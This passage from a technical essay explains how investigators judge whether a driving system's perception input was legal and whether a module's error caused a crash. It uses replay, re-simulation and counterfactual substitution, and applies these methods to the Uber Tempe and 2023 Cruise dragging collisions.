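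A maker's test results can mislead in the other direction, by making the software's flags look more reliable than they are on the road. NHTSA asked Tesla for the true and false positives and negatives of its degradation software, along with the threshold. If half the images in such a test showed fog or glare, 95% of the flags from the detector above would be right, but only 16% would be right on roads where 1% of images are affected.

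An investigator can also easily count the same evidence twice. If they raised the prior because the image looked foggy, a flag that responds to fog adds little. Ten flagged frames from one second are not ten separate pieces of evidence, because they show almost the same picture. Two independent flags would raise a 1% prior to 78%, but flags on two neighbouring frames may raise it barely more than one flag would.

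A report should therefore give the detector's error rates and the resulting probability for several plausible priors. For the detector above, a flag multiplies the odds that the input is unfamiliar by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, whatever the prior. A reader who disagrees with the investigator's priors can then redo the calculation.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as illegal

An input can be legal even if it is certainly unfamiliar to the model. A pedestrian in a carnival costume may resemble nothing in the training set, but people in costumes cross city streets. If unfamiliar inputs were illegal, a company could excuse failures at night by collecting fewer nighttime images.

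With driver assistance, the driver is responsible for handling untested situations. At higher levels of automation, as Marko and colleagues point out, that responsibility passes to the vehicle, so its maker can't treat every unexpected situation as outside what the vehicle was designed to handle.

Networks also fail on familiar inputs. The detector that Yatbaz and colleagues tested missed something in 15% of frames, although the test scenes came from the same collection as the training scenes. Zimmermann and Holzbach (2026) point out in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* that out-of-distribution methods look for unfamiliar inputs and do not directly predict when a detector will fail. Their method compares the detector's features with those of a general-purpose vision model and rejects an image if the two differ too much. On a collection of everyday photographs, at a false positive rate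 of 5%, this raised the share of people detected in the accepted images from 64.3% to 84.5%, so the detector still missed about one in six.

The choice of features can change the answer too. Yatbaz and colleagues got their best results from the early and middle layers of the network, and adding a later layer made the results worse. Two experts who use different layers could disagree about the same crash image.

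Expressing the same measurements in a different form can change their density scores. If the distances in a set of laser returns are spread evenly from 1 to 100 metres, every distance has the same density. But if an engineer stores 1 ÷ distance instead, the density at 100 metres becomes 10,000 times the density at 1 metre, and nearby objects look highly unusual. An investigator should therefore choose the features, the comparison data and the threshold before computing the score for the crash image.

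There is also a limit that no choice of features can remove. A detector that accepts most familiar inputs must accept some region of all possible inputs, and an unfamiliar input may fall within that region. If P is the distribution of familiar inputs and Q the distribution of unfamiliar ones, every detector obeys this rule:

false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If TV is 0.6, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs must miss at least 35% of unfamiliar ones. Nobody knows Q, the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, for everything a car might meet, and without some assumption about Q, no method can guarantee that it will catch any particular share of them.

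### Searching the training set and testing similar scenes

Because of these objections, a score alone can't settle the question, but an investigator with access to the training data and the model can gather better evidence, most directly by searching the training set for scenes like the one in the crash. The search requires the exact data used to train the model in the car, since the company may have added images from the crash afterwards.

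The search should use both features and labels. For a missed cyclist, the investigator can crop the cyclist from the image and retrieve the training crops with the closest features, then search the labels for partly hidden cyclists at night and at a similar distance. Using both guards against features that ignore an important detail and labels that omit it. People should then check the matches and their labels, because a hundred similar cyclists are little help if half are labeled "pedestrian".

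The investigator should count separate scenes rather than frames. A 20-second clip labelled twice a second contains 40 labelled frames, but they may all show one cyclist on one street. Thirty frames from thirty streets are much stronger evidence that the training data covered the situation.

Close matches with correct labels make it hard for a company to argue that the input was outside what the module was meant to handle. A lack of matches is weaker evidence, because networks often handle inputs unlike their training examples, but it does show that the developer had no direct examples to support using the module in that situation. In its letter, NHTSA asks for similar evidence about the degradation software: the size of each dataset, the number of examples with fog, glare and airborne dust, and ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the software.

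The next step is to measure how often the module fails in similar scenes that it wasn't trained on. Suppose the investigator finds 200 such scenes and the detector misses the cyclist in 6. The miss rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%. The module could normally handle this kind of input, so the company can't easily call the crash scene exceptional. With only 30 scenes, the true miss rate could be nearly 10% even if the detector found the cyclist in all of them.

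A high miss rate is harder to interpret. A detector that misses the cyclist in 120 of the 200 scenes clearly couldn't handle them, but the input still counts as legal if the company let its cars drive in such scenes. The miss rate is then evidence against whoever approved the module.

The investigator can also rerun the detector after slightly changing the crash image, such as by shifting it a few pixels, adjusting its brightness, adding a little noise or replacing the background behind the cyclist. If the detector finds the cyclist in 90 of 100 slightly altered images, the module can handle almost identical inputs, which supports a finding that the input was legal. If small changes never help but removing the glare does, the glare probably caused the miss.

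Edited images can mislead, because the editing itself may make them unfamiliar to the detector. The investigator should make the same changes to images in which the detector originally found the cyclist. If replacing the background also causes misses in those images, the investigator can learn little from the edited crash image about whether the original background caused the miss.

### Reporting legality as a grade

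A yes-or-no finding would hide how much of this evidence is a matter of degree. The investigator can instead place the input on a scale and state which evidence supports the grade:

| Grade | Typical evidence | What follows if the output was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly legal | Valid data, declared conditions, matches in many separate training scenes, few misses in similar scenes | The module is at fault |
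| Probably legal | Valid data and an ordinary situation for a driver, but few training matches | The module is probably at fault, and the choice of training data needs examining |
| Uncertain | Partly degraded data, or an unusual scene with no clear statement of what the maker intended | Report the verdict for both possibilities |
| Clearly not legal | A relevant failure such as a frozen frame, or a condition that the maker excluded and kept its cars away from | Examine the sensors, the monitor and whoever let the car drive there |

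The grade should apply to a particular module at the moment its output was needed. If glare hid the cyclist two seconds before impact but not four seconds before, when the car could still have stopped, investigators should grade the earlier image. The same frame may also get different grades for the object detector and the degradation software.

When a grade is uncertain, investigators should state in the report what missing evidence would settle it. For a crash in fog, that might be the number of foggy scenes in the training set or the distance at which the maker expected the network to recognise a car. If the maker has those figures and won't release them, investigators should report that too, because readers may otherwise think the uncertainty comes from the fog rather than from the withheld figures.

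## Testing whether the module's output caused the crash

If the perception module received a legal input and returned an output that broke the interface expectation, it made an error, but the car might have crashed anyway. To find out whether the error caused the crash, an investigator has to work out what the car would have done with a correct output, which usually means running the software again.

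Many errors do no harm. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, took 100 simulated drives that had gone normally and added random errors to one module's output at a time. They used Pylot, an open-source driving system, and ran each test three times. For perception, they enlarged, shrank or shifted the box that marks each object. The table gives the maximum size of the errors and the share of drives that then failed:

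| Module and error sizes | Small errors | Medium errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (10%, 20%, 50%) | 3% | 4% | 19% |
| Prediction (0.1, 0.5, 1 metre) | 1% | 17% | 45% |
| Planning (0.1, 0.2, 0.5 metres) | 3% | 15% | 31% |

(Wang and colleagues report the 4% as 6%, but their three runs of 3%, 1% and 9% average 4%.) The errors were random, so many probably cancelled out from one frame to the next, and none of them removed an object from the list. Omitting a pedestrian from every frame for two seconds is much more dangerous. Even so, the investigator can't assume that a wrong output shortly before a crash caused it.

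### Log replay and re-simulation

Log replay means feeding the recorded data to the software again while the car's recorded motion stays fixed. An investigator should first replay the log through the original software to check that it returns the recorded outputs. The investigator can then feed the same frames to a corrected version to see whether it detects the pedestrian.

Replay stops being valid soon after the new software would have steered or braked differently. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second when the new software starts braking at 5 metres per second squared (m/s²). After half a second, the real car would be 0.6 metres behind its recorded position. After two seconds, it would be 10 metres behind and travelling at half the recorded speed. But the recorded frames still come from the original positions, so the pedestrian appears 10 metres too close, and the recording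 ends in a collision whatever the software does. The recorded speed doesn't fall either, so the software may command harder braking because its braking appears to have no effect.

Replay can therefore show that a corrected version would have started to brake, but not that the car would have stopped. Re-simulation can test whether the car would have stopped, because the software runs in a reconstructed scene where its decisions change what happens next. The simulator moves the car and calculates what its sensors would pick up from the new position.

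Simulating the crash requires some guesswork. Simulated images differ from real ones, so a detector that failed on the real frame may succeed on the simulated one. The investigator also has to decide how other people would have reacted. A pedestrian who sees a car slow down may stop, hurry or carry on, and moving her along her recorded path in the simulation means assuming that she would have carried on.

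### Why reruns of the same scene disagree

A car that crashed on the road may not crash every time in simulation, even with the original software, partly because message timing varies between runs. A planner normally reads the newest object list available when it starts work, so if a list arrives 5 milliseconds later in the rerun, the planner may use the previous one. Such delays are hard to control because many programs share the same processors and the operating system decides which runs first. A slower computer may also drop frames that the car's computer processed.

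Modules also have hidden state, such as the tracker's list of objects or the planner's previous path, which may differ between runs.

Numerical differences are usually the smallest. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In the 32-bit format common in neural networks, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, because the format can't store the extra 1 in so large a number. Graphics processors divide long sums among many threads, and some programs add the partial results in whatever order the threads finish. The effect is normally tiny, but it can push a detection score across its threshold.

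*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, ICSE 2026) measured how much reruns vary in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. In both, the planner always gave the same output for the same input, but it didn't receive the same inputs at the same times in every run. In one scene, an Apollo car had to drive around a stationary vehicle near another car waiting at a red light. It stopped safely behind the waiting car in 16 of 20 runs, but sometimes it cut across that car and hit it.

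The researchers generated 6,158 Apollo scenarios, of which 658 ended in a collision, and reran each one nine times. Each round reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, but only 471 (72%) recurred in all nine.

To solve this, the researchers record the messages between modules and work out afterwards which ones the planner used for each path. The planner can't have used a message published after the path, or one older than the message of the same type that it used last time. It probably used the newest one available. The researchers then feed the reconstructed inputs to the planner in their original order, which also restores its internal state, and compare the new path with the recorded one.

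The reconstructed inputs reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 paths exactly, or 97%, while rerunning the whole system reproduced an average of only 1,116. The reconstructed inputs also reproduced the faulty plan behind all 658 collisions, every time. The method worked well on Autoware too, although many of those scenes had the car driving straight ahead in little traffic.

An earlier remedy was to save a component's state while it ran. PlanFuzz, a testing tool from 2022, modified the planner so it could record and restore its own state. Recording from inside a module can slow it down. When Huai and colleagues recorded the planner's inputs from inside, they added 50 milliseconds to a step that normally took 220. Recording the messages from outside added no delay, but the planner's inputs are small. They acknowledge that recording raw sensor data can slow the system, and they did not test their method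 on perception. If the car has logged which messages each module read, the investigator doesn't need to reconstruct them.

The variation between runs also determines how many reruns an investigator needs. Suppose the original software crashes in 20% of reruns. If the investigator corrects the perception output and the next run is safe, that is weak evidence that the correction helped, because 80% of runs were safe anyway. If the correction had no effect, the chance of n safe runs in a row would be 0.8ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 14 runs. If the original software crashes in 90% of reruns, two safe runs are enough, since the chance of getting both by luck is 1%.

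### Replacing one module's output

In counterfactual substitution, the investigator replaces one module's output with a corrected one to see whether the crash still happens. Wan and colleagues turned this into an algorithm for simulated crashes in Apollo. A simulator knows where every object is and where it will go, so it can supply perfect outputs for perception, for prediction and for localisation, which estimates the car's own position. To imitate perfect control, it moves the car exactly along the planned path. The algorithm has three steps:

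1. Replace the outputs of all these modules, leaving only the planner unchanged. If the car still crashes, blame the planner.
2. If the crash disappears, restore the original modules and replace one at a time. Blame the first module whose replacement prevents the crash.
3. Correct that module's outputs only from a chosen moment onwards, and search for the latest moment that still prevents the crash.

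The tool handles the planner differently because there is no perfect planner to substitute for it. If the first step suggests that the planner is at fault, the tool searches the planner's output for the first path that breaks a driving rule.

Wan, Huai and colleagues illustrate the first step in *Demo* with a car that stopped permanently because of two stationary objects beside the road. The car still stopped after they replaced every module except the planner. In their main study, Wan and colleagues traced a similar stop to a fixed safety margin beside obstacles. They compared the code that ran in a failed case with the code that ran in a normal one, which narrowed the search from about 400,000 lines to 53.

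The third step is a binary search. Suppose perception produced 600 object lists in the minute before the crash. The investigator first corrects every list from number 300 onwards. If this prevents the crash, the investigator starts the corrections at 450 in the next run. If the car then crashes, the following run starts at 375. Each run halves the range, so about ten runs narrow 600 lists to one.

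That list marks the last moment at which correct perception could still have prevented the crash. It is not necessarily the first wrong list, and correcting it alone might not be enough, since the algorithm also corrects every list after it. The search finds this moment by experiment, but an investigator could also estimate it from the car's speed and brakes.

The search can go wrong if reruns vary, because a single misleading result sends it into the wrong half. If each run has a 10% chance of misleading the investigator, the chance that all ten runs are right is only 35%, so the investigator should repeat each step. Messages also differ between reruns, so Wan and colleagues match them by the car's position, speed and acceleration.

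The researchers tested the tool on eight real bugs. They reconstructed six from a search of 9,711 code changes in Apollo's public records and took the other two from earlier research. The tool found the right module and the right message for all eight, in 2 to 17 minutes. The perfect score on modules is less impressive because seven of the bugs were in the planner, so a tool that always named the planner would have found the right module 88% of the time.

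The researchers also added 39 artificial faults, 17 of them in perception, such as missed objects and wrong distances. The tool always found the right module, and found the right message in 38 cases. Wan and colleagues report this as over 98%, although 38 of 39 is 97%, and say it took about 20 minutes. The test was easier than a real investigation because the added faults caused the crashes, and replacing perception's output with the simulator's own data was bound to remove any fault there.

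### Changing the scene and the settings

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) changes the scene and a module's settings rather than replacing any module's output. It first looks for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the crash, such as moving another car slightly. It then compares the messages from the crash with those from the safe run to find the first module whose output changed significantly. Finally, it restores the original scene and searches that module's settings for a small change that prevents the crash.

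In one type of crash, an Apollo car hit a slow-moving car that it had treated as stationary. The other car was moving at 0.98 metres per second, just below Apollo's threshold of 0.99 for treating an object as stationary. Raising the other car's speed to 1.2 prevented the collision, and so did lowering the threshold to 0.50.

The researchers tested ROCAS on 144 simulated collisions and sudden stops of 12 types, and found a responsible setting for ten types. They attribute the other two to missing features, such as the ability to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side or behind. Limiting the search to one main module removed an average of 85.8% of Apollo's 1,114 settings. The search then took 1.7 hours on average. Without this reduction, the search found nothing in 12 hours. For an Apollo car that wouldn't drive between two stopped vehicles, ROCAS identified the same safety margin that Wan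 and colleagues had found.

Changing a setting can prevent a crash even when that setting didn't cause it. LAV, a research driving system, stopped in a roundabout because its network mistook a red truck for a red light. The network put the probability that the car should brake at about 0.2, above the braking threshold of 0.1. Raising the threshold prevents the stop, but the network still mistakes trucks for traffic lights. In another case, where LAV responded to the wrong traffic light, the tool raised the threshold to 0.9, which might cause the car to drive through a real red light.

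Feng and colleagues tested the new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original scenes, and all the new settings did better than the old ones. But scenes so similar to the originals are a poor test of whether a new setting causes other failures. When the fault is in a learned model, a search like this may only find settings that hide it.

### Comparing the modules without replacing anything

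Wang and colleagues built MoDitector to generate crashes in which only one module had made an error. The tool compares each module's output with the simulator's data, after allowing for errors in what the module received. If perception places a car half a metre too far left, the tool shifts the car's true path by the same amount before judging the prediction. It counts the planner as wrong only if the planner's path hits an object where the earlier modules had placed it. An investigator can use the same approach after a real crash, with labels made by people instead of the simulator's data.

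MoDitector found about 217 such crashes across four modules, while the best earlier tool found 79. For perception alone, MoDitector found about 55 and the earlier tool about 18. However, an error just before a crash may not have caused it, and MoDitector doesn't test this by substitution. Its published formula for perception error averages only over objects that the software detected, so a pedestrian the software missed altogether doesn't count. The formula also gives even a perfectly placed box an error of 0.5 if the object is at half the maximum range.

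Antonante and colleagues look for faults without a record of what was really there, by comparing modules' outputs while the car is driving. The comparison typically takes less than 5 milliseconds. A mismatch between the camera's list of objects and the laser scanner's doesn't show which list is wrong, and it may be a false alarm.

Several comparisons together can narrow down which component was wrong. One of the researchers' methods looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the results. If the camera's list disagrees with both the laser scanner's list and the combined list that the car uses, the simplest explanation is that the camera is wrong. But the software builds the combined list partly from laser data, so a laser error could have made both of those lists wrong. Engineers can build such dependencies into the method if they know about them.

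A disagreement in the log is a good clue about which output to replace first, but it can't show what caused the crash, because the faulty output may never have affected the car's path.

### What is different about a real crash

These tools rely on the exact position of every object, perfect replacement outputs and as many reruns as the researchers want, which only a simulator provides. When the faults are artificial, the researchers also know in advance what caused the crash. Feng and colleagues say they used simulated crashes because companies rarely release data from real ones and real-world experiments are often too expensive.

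An investigator can still replace the perception output after a real crash, and in one respect this is easier than rerunning perception. The prediction and planning modules take a list of objects as input, so the investigator can give them the labelled positions and let a simulator move the car, without creating artificial camera images. This requires working copies of those modules and a reasonable model of the car's brakes and steering.

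Choosing what to use as the correct output is harder. A perfect list would include the pedestrian at her exact position from the moment she came into view, which no detector can guarantee. If such a list prevents the crash, perception may still have met every requirement. A fairer test uses the worst output that the interface expectation allows. If perception had half a second to report a person and could misplace her by half a metre, the investigator should add her half a second late and half a metre out of place. If this prevents the crash, the module's failure to meet the expectation was a cause. If the car still crashes, meeting the expectation would not have been enough to prevent it.

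In Tempe, the choice of class could have determined the result. With a consistent "pedestrian" label, the software could have predicted that the woman would cross the road, but with a consistent "bicycle" label, it might still have predicted that she would follow the lane.

### Uber's rerun of the Tempe data

Uber reran the Tempe sensor data after the NTSB asked how the company's later changes would have affected the outcome. The September 2018 version of the software recognised Herzberg at 88 metres and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. According to Uber, it also predicted that she would cross into the car's path.

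If Uber's account is accurate, the sensors had captured enough information to recognise Herzberg at that distance, so the company couldn't blame the original failure on darkness or the sensors' range. This is evidence that the input was legal.

The rerun could not show directly that the car would have stopped, because the recorded frames no longer applied once the new software started braking. Four seconds before impact, the car was about 76 metres from the point of collision and travelling at 45 mph. A calculation shows that braking at just under 3 m/s² would have stopped it in time, even with the original limit on how quickly braking could build up.

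The same calculation helps to narrow down which of the many changes in the September software mattered. Uber had removed the one-second delay before emergency braking and allowed braking to build up faster. Neither change was necessary here, because a stop at 3 m/s² was within the old limits and would not have triggered the delay. The changes that mattered must have been in how the software recognised Herzberg or predicted her path. Such changes included the retained tracking history and a new way of combining sensor data, and the rerun tested them all together.

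A better test would have started by running the replay on the original software, to confirm that it reproduced the classes in the log. Uber could then have added the tracking history alone, corrected the class alone, and then done both together. The NTSB does not report such a series or say how many times Uber ran the test.

Uber also chose the software version, ran the test and reported the result, at a time when it wanted to return to public roads. The NTSB does not say whether it repeated the test or whether Uber had used the crash recording to develop the new version. If engineers had adjusted the software until it handled this recording, its success would be weak evidence of how it would handle other pedestrians. Software that reacts sooner may also brake for hazards that don't exist. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but its road testing by then was limited to 25 mph.

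### When several corrections would each have prevented the crash

In Tempe, classifying Herzberg correctly and consistently would probably have prevented the crash. A prediction module that used her sideways movement would probably have prevented it too, even with the wrong class. Each module's developers could therefore correctly point out that the other module could have prevented the crash.

The algorithm from Wan and colleagues tests perception first, then prediction, control and localisation, and stops at the first replacement that prevents the crash. If replacing either perception or prediction would prevent it, the algorithm attributes the crash to perception alone because it tests perception first. An investigator should test every module and report every replacement that prevents the crash.

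The investigator can then assign fault by checking which of those modules broke its interface expectation on a legal input. Without this second step, the investigator could blame almost any module, since a planner that never exceeded 10 mph would prevent most serious crashes. Feng and colleagues avoid such trivial solutions by requiring the car to follow nearly its original path until shortly before the crash.

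Sometimes two faults would each have caused the crash alone. Suppose perception misses a pedestrian, and a fault in the control module would have blocked the brakes anyway. Correcting either module alone doesn't prevent the crash, so testing one module at a time would wrongly rule out both. The investigator also has to correct modules in pairs, which for five modules adds ten tests to the five single-module tests.

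Wan and colleagues assume that only one module is at fault, citing Waymo cars that had driven up to 18,000 miles between human interventions. If two faults are independent and each occurs once every 18,000 miles, the chance of both occurring in a given mile is about 1 in 324 million. But faults in the same scene are often related. An unlit road could cause the perception module to lose track of a pedestrian, leaving the prediction module with too little history to forecast her path.

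Wang and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the assumption. They generated collisions with two older testing tools and could not attribute 47 of the 98 from one tool, or 190 of the 265 from the other, to a single module. In most of these, several modules had made errors before the crash. Some were probably harmless, and only substitution, including in pairs, could have identified which ones caused the crashes.

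## The steps applied to the Cruise collision of October 2023

Several parts of a driverless car's software also went wrong in a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, and enough of the record is public to apply every step to it. At 9:29 p.m. the car, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both set off when the light changed. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

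The Nissan hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which ran her over and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, the robotaxi set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

### The data and who analysed it

The robotaxi sent Cruise's remote assistance centre a 3-second video within seconds and a 14-second video three minutes later. Neither showed the dragging. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, stayed in the car until Cruise took the car back to its own building at 1:30 a.m. The video was ready to view at 2:14 a.m., but the system sent no notification until 6:28 a.m., after the rest of the car's data had uploaded. By then an engineer had worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath.

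Police could have impounded the car, but they let Cruise take it away in exchange for a copy of the 14-second video. That left the only complete record with the company whose software was in question. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) found no mention of a method for preserving evidence beyond downloading the car's data. Nothing in the published record suggests that Cruise altered the data, but an independent copy would have shown whether it had.

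Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical root cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which also had GM as a client, to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a single filing. Exponent inspected the car, interviewed Cruise's engineers and went through the recorded perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame. It could not guarantee that the material it relied on from Cruise was accurate or complete, and it lacked the time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Cruise announced that Exponent's findings were consistent with its own internal analysis. This agreement is weaker confirmation than an independent analysis would have given, because Exponent had read the internal analysis and worked from the same data.

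Cruise also decided what the public could read. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that Cruise had blacked out even the number of cameras on the car. Cruise blacked out almost all of the section on how the software interpreted the scene around the impact, which is a more serious loss for an investigator. Readers get Exponent's conclusions about the software's outputs but few of the outputs themselves. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) applies a 159-question assurance framework to the public record of the crash and could assess only 51 of the questions. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

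### The timeline

Exponent set time zero at the first contact between the robotaxi and the woman. Koopman combined its text, tables and graphs into one sequence, and the main entries are these:

| Time (seconds) | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.8 | | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
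| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | | The robotaxi's software drops her track |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.41 | | The software predicts a collision with something in the lane |
| −0.3 | | The software correctly classifies her for the last time |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
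| 0 | 18.6 | Impact, which the software identifies as a side impact |
| 0.23 | | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | | The car sets off again |
| 5.8 | | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to its final stop |

The entries at −2.0 and −0.3 seconds are compatible. The software had tracked the woman without trouble for more than 35 seconds, lost her while she was tumbling over the Nissan, and then detected and classified her only intermittently. It no longer had a steady position for her, so a reader who saw only the logged classes could wrongly conclude that it had followed her almost to the impact. It braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead, which Cruise had programmed it to treat as a possible pedestrian.

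At 18.4 to 19.1 mph, a car covers about 21.5 feet in 0.78 seconds, which matches the distance Exponent gives for the last moments before impact. The later figures are less consistent. The dragging lasted 7 seconds, and Exponent gives a top speed of 7.7 mph. If the speed had risen and fallen steadily, the car would have covered about 39 feet rather than the reported 20. Either the car barely moved for part of that time, or the top speed partly reflects slipping wheels. Koopman reads a graph as showing the left front wheel spinning at perhaps 20 mph, so an investigator should measure the distance from the video or the marks on the road.

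### What the post-crash software relied on

The car's behavior after the impact depended mainly on the output of its collision detection subsystem. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), this subsystem detects a collision and chooses a response based on who or what was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. That night, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, whereas a side impact led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over out of traffic.

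An investigator can infer the interface expectation from that rule. Because the car could drive on after a "side impact", the rest of the system depended on the subsystem never reporting one while a person might be in front of or under the car, but it did so in this collision.

The error began when perception lost a reliable track of the woman. The subsystem used an object's track from just before contact to locate an impact. The lidar sensors that supplied this information could not correct the track because she was lying close to the car, in an area they barely covered. Only her raised leg, bent up and out towards the next lane, was in their view. The resulting track did not match her actual position, so the subsystem placed her beside the car.

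The class that perception assigned to the pedestrian made no difference here, unlike in Tempe. The collision logic treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians. The car would have responded the same way if perception had classified her correctly throughout but still put her in the wrong place.

Even a side impact should not have made the car move, because an outermost lane stop requires the car to be in the outermost lane, and it already was. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not register the car's position as valid and drove on to find another. According to Quinn Emanuel, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped after 20 feet because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction of the car.

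The car had other evidence that someone was underneath. A camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Koopman suggests in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that Cruise had not trained it on images of legs sticking out from under the car. This is an inference from the software's failure, but the images show that the car could have avoided the dragging without an extra sensor underneath. The car had also requested remote assistance but moved off without waiting for an answer.

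### Whether the car had to handle this situation

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the crash an "edge case". Two other Cruise executives, one from government affairs and one from the legal department, used the stronger phrase "insane hypothetical" just after meeting California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Their messages, transcribed by the software writer Dan Luu, show them complaining that DMV officials expected the robotaxi to predict another driver's hit-and-run and brake in advance. Their objection concerns the seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, not the decision to drive on afterwards. Koopman takes the phrase as a comment on how impractical it was to track the woman, which is broader than its meaning in the messages.

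Exponent's comparison with human drivers gives that objection some support. People typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking from the robotaxi's speed takes at least another 1.1 seconds. The robotaxi hit the woman 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent accepts that some drivers would have noticed the first impact and braked.

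Koopman answers that pedestrians being hit and thrown into other lanes is "quite foreseeable", and that a robotaxi must respond reasonably to crashes other people start. He also criticises the robotaxi for speeding up by 8 mph before the crash, while the woman was in its lane. It sped up because it predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down as they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If she had seen the Nissan coming and run back, she would have crossed the robotaxi's path.

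Koopman has the better argument. By Cruise's own estimate, a collision with a risk of serious injury from this subsystem could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 100 million miles a year would have one to ten such collisions. The car also had the information it needed to anticipate the Nissan's collision with the woman. At −4.8 seconds, its predicted paths for the two were already consistent with a collision, but the software compared each path only with the robotaxi's own route, never with the other path.

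The verdict table of legal inputs and expected outputs needs a separate entry for each module, because their inputs differed:

| Module and time | Input | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, −4.8 to −2.9 s | Clearly legal, with the woman and the Nissan both in view and tracked | No collision between them considered | At fault if Cruise required such forecasts; otherwise the requirement was missing |
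| Tracking, −2.0 to −0.3 s | Probably legal, with working sensors but a tumbling person | Track lost | Probably at fault |
| Tracking, at impact | Uncertain, with the lidar view mostly blocked but her legs visible to a camera | Wrong position | Depends on whether it had to use the camera |
| Collision detection, at impact | A track with the wrong position | "Side impact" | Used outside its input domain if its design assumed accurate tracks |

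Broken sensors do not explain these results. A technician had recalibrated the right front camera that morning after the car signaled that it was needed, and the camera then passed its tests.

The grade for tracking between −2.0 and −0.3 seconds is the most open to dispute. Few training images are likely to show a person tumbling over a car's roof, and Cruise could argue that no tracker would have succeeded. An investigator would want to know how often this tracker lost people who were falling or half hidden. But the software had tracked her until a car hit her a few feet away, which was good evidence that she was still nearby.

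Cruise can't make the same argument about collision detection. Software that decides what to do after hitting a pedestrian has to allow for the pedestrian being under the car. If its designers knew that lidar sees poorly close to the bumper, they also knew that the tracks would be least reliable at the moment of impact. They could have let the subsystem report "location unknown" and made the car stay still whenever it did. The last verdict in the table therefore points to whoever designed the connection between tracking and collision detection.

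### Which correction would have prevented which harm

Counterfactual substitution gives different results for the strike and the dragging. A correct collision type could not have prevented the strike, because the subsystem produced that output only after contact. But Exponent calculated that a brake command at −0.78 seconds would have avoided contact, even allowing for the delay in the brakes.

That was the moment she landed in the lane, so software that responded only to her arrival would have had no time to process the sensor data. The actual command came 0.53 seconds later and took only 0.5 mph off the car's speed. A smaller improvement would still have helped. If the brakes respond 0.2 seconds after a command, Exponent's figures imply braking at about 6.9 m/s², and a command at −0.53 seconds would have cut the impact speed from 18.6 to about 12 mph. Exponent did not calculate this benefit.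 Koopman notes that faster reactions usually bring more false alarms.

Exponent's summary is harder to accept. It concludes that the robotaxi might still have hit the woman even if its software had responded to the Nissan's collision with her. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, when the robotaxi was about 23 metres from where it would hit her. Even if the software had taken a full second to respond, braking at only 2 m/s² would have stopped the car in time. The conclusion fits a human driver with ordinary reactions, but it conflicts with Exponent's own deadline of −0.78 seconds. Cruise went further in its announcement, writing that the car "unavoidably struck her".

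Correcting the collision type would have prevented the dragging. If the subsystem had reported a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Exponent therefore names the false report of a side impact as the root cause of the movement. Correcting the map would probably have prevented the dragging too, since the car would have recognised that it was already in the right lane. Exponent counts the map error as a contributing factor. Koopman objects to relying on the map at all here, because mapping errors are inevitable and the system has to be safe despite them.

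The late braking contributed to both harms, including the dragging, because the woman would never have been under the car if it had braked in time. The collision detection subsystem was still at fault, since it exists for cases where the car has failed to avoid someone.

On the morning after the crash, Vogt suggested simulating what a robotaxi would have done in the Nissan's position, according to messages that Luu transcribed. Cruise's chief operating officer expected that it would have stopped. Such a test could show that the Nissan's driver performed badly, but not which of the robotaxi's own modules had failed.

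### How a car can fail with no fault in it

Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. This fits the account above if a "fault" means a departure from the design, such as a dead sensor or a program that stops running. Each part seems to have worked as Cruise designed it. The tracker dropped an object it could no longer follow, the collision detection subsystem used the track it had, and the response logic pulled the car over because that was the rule for a side impact.

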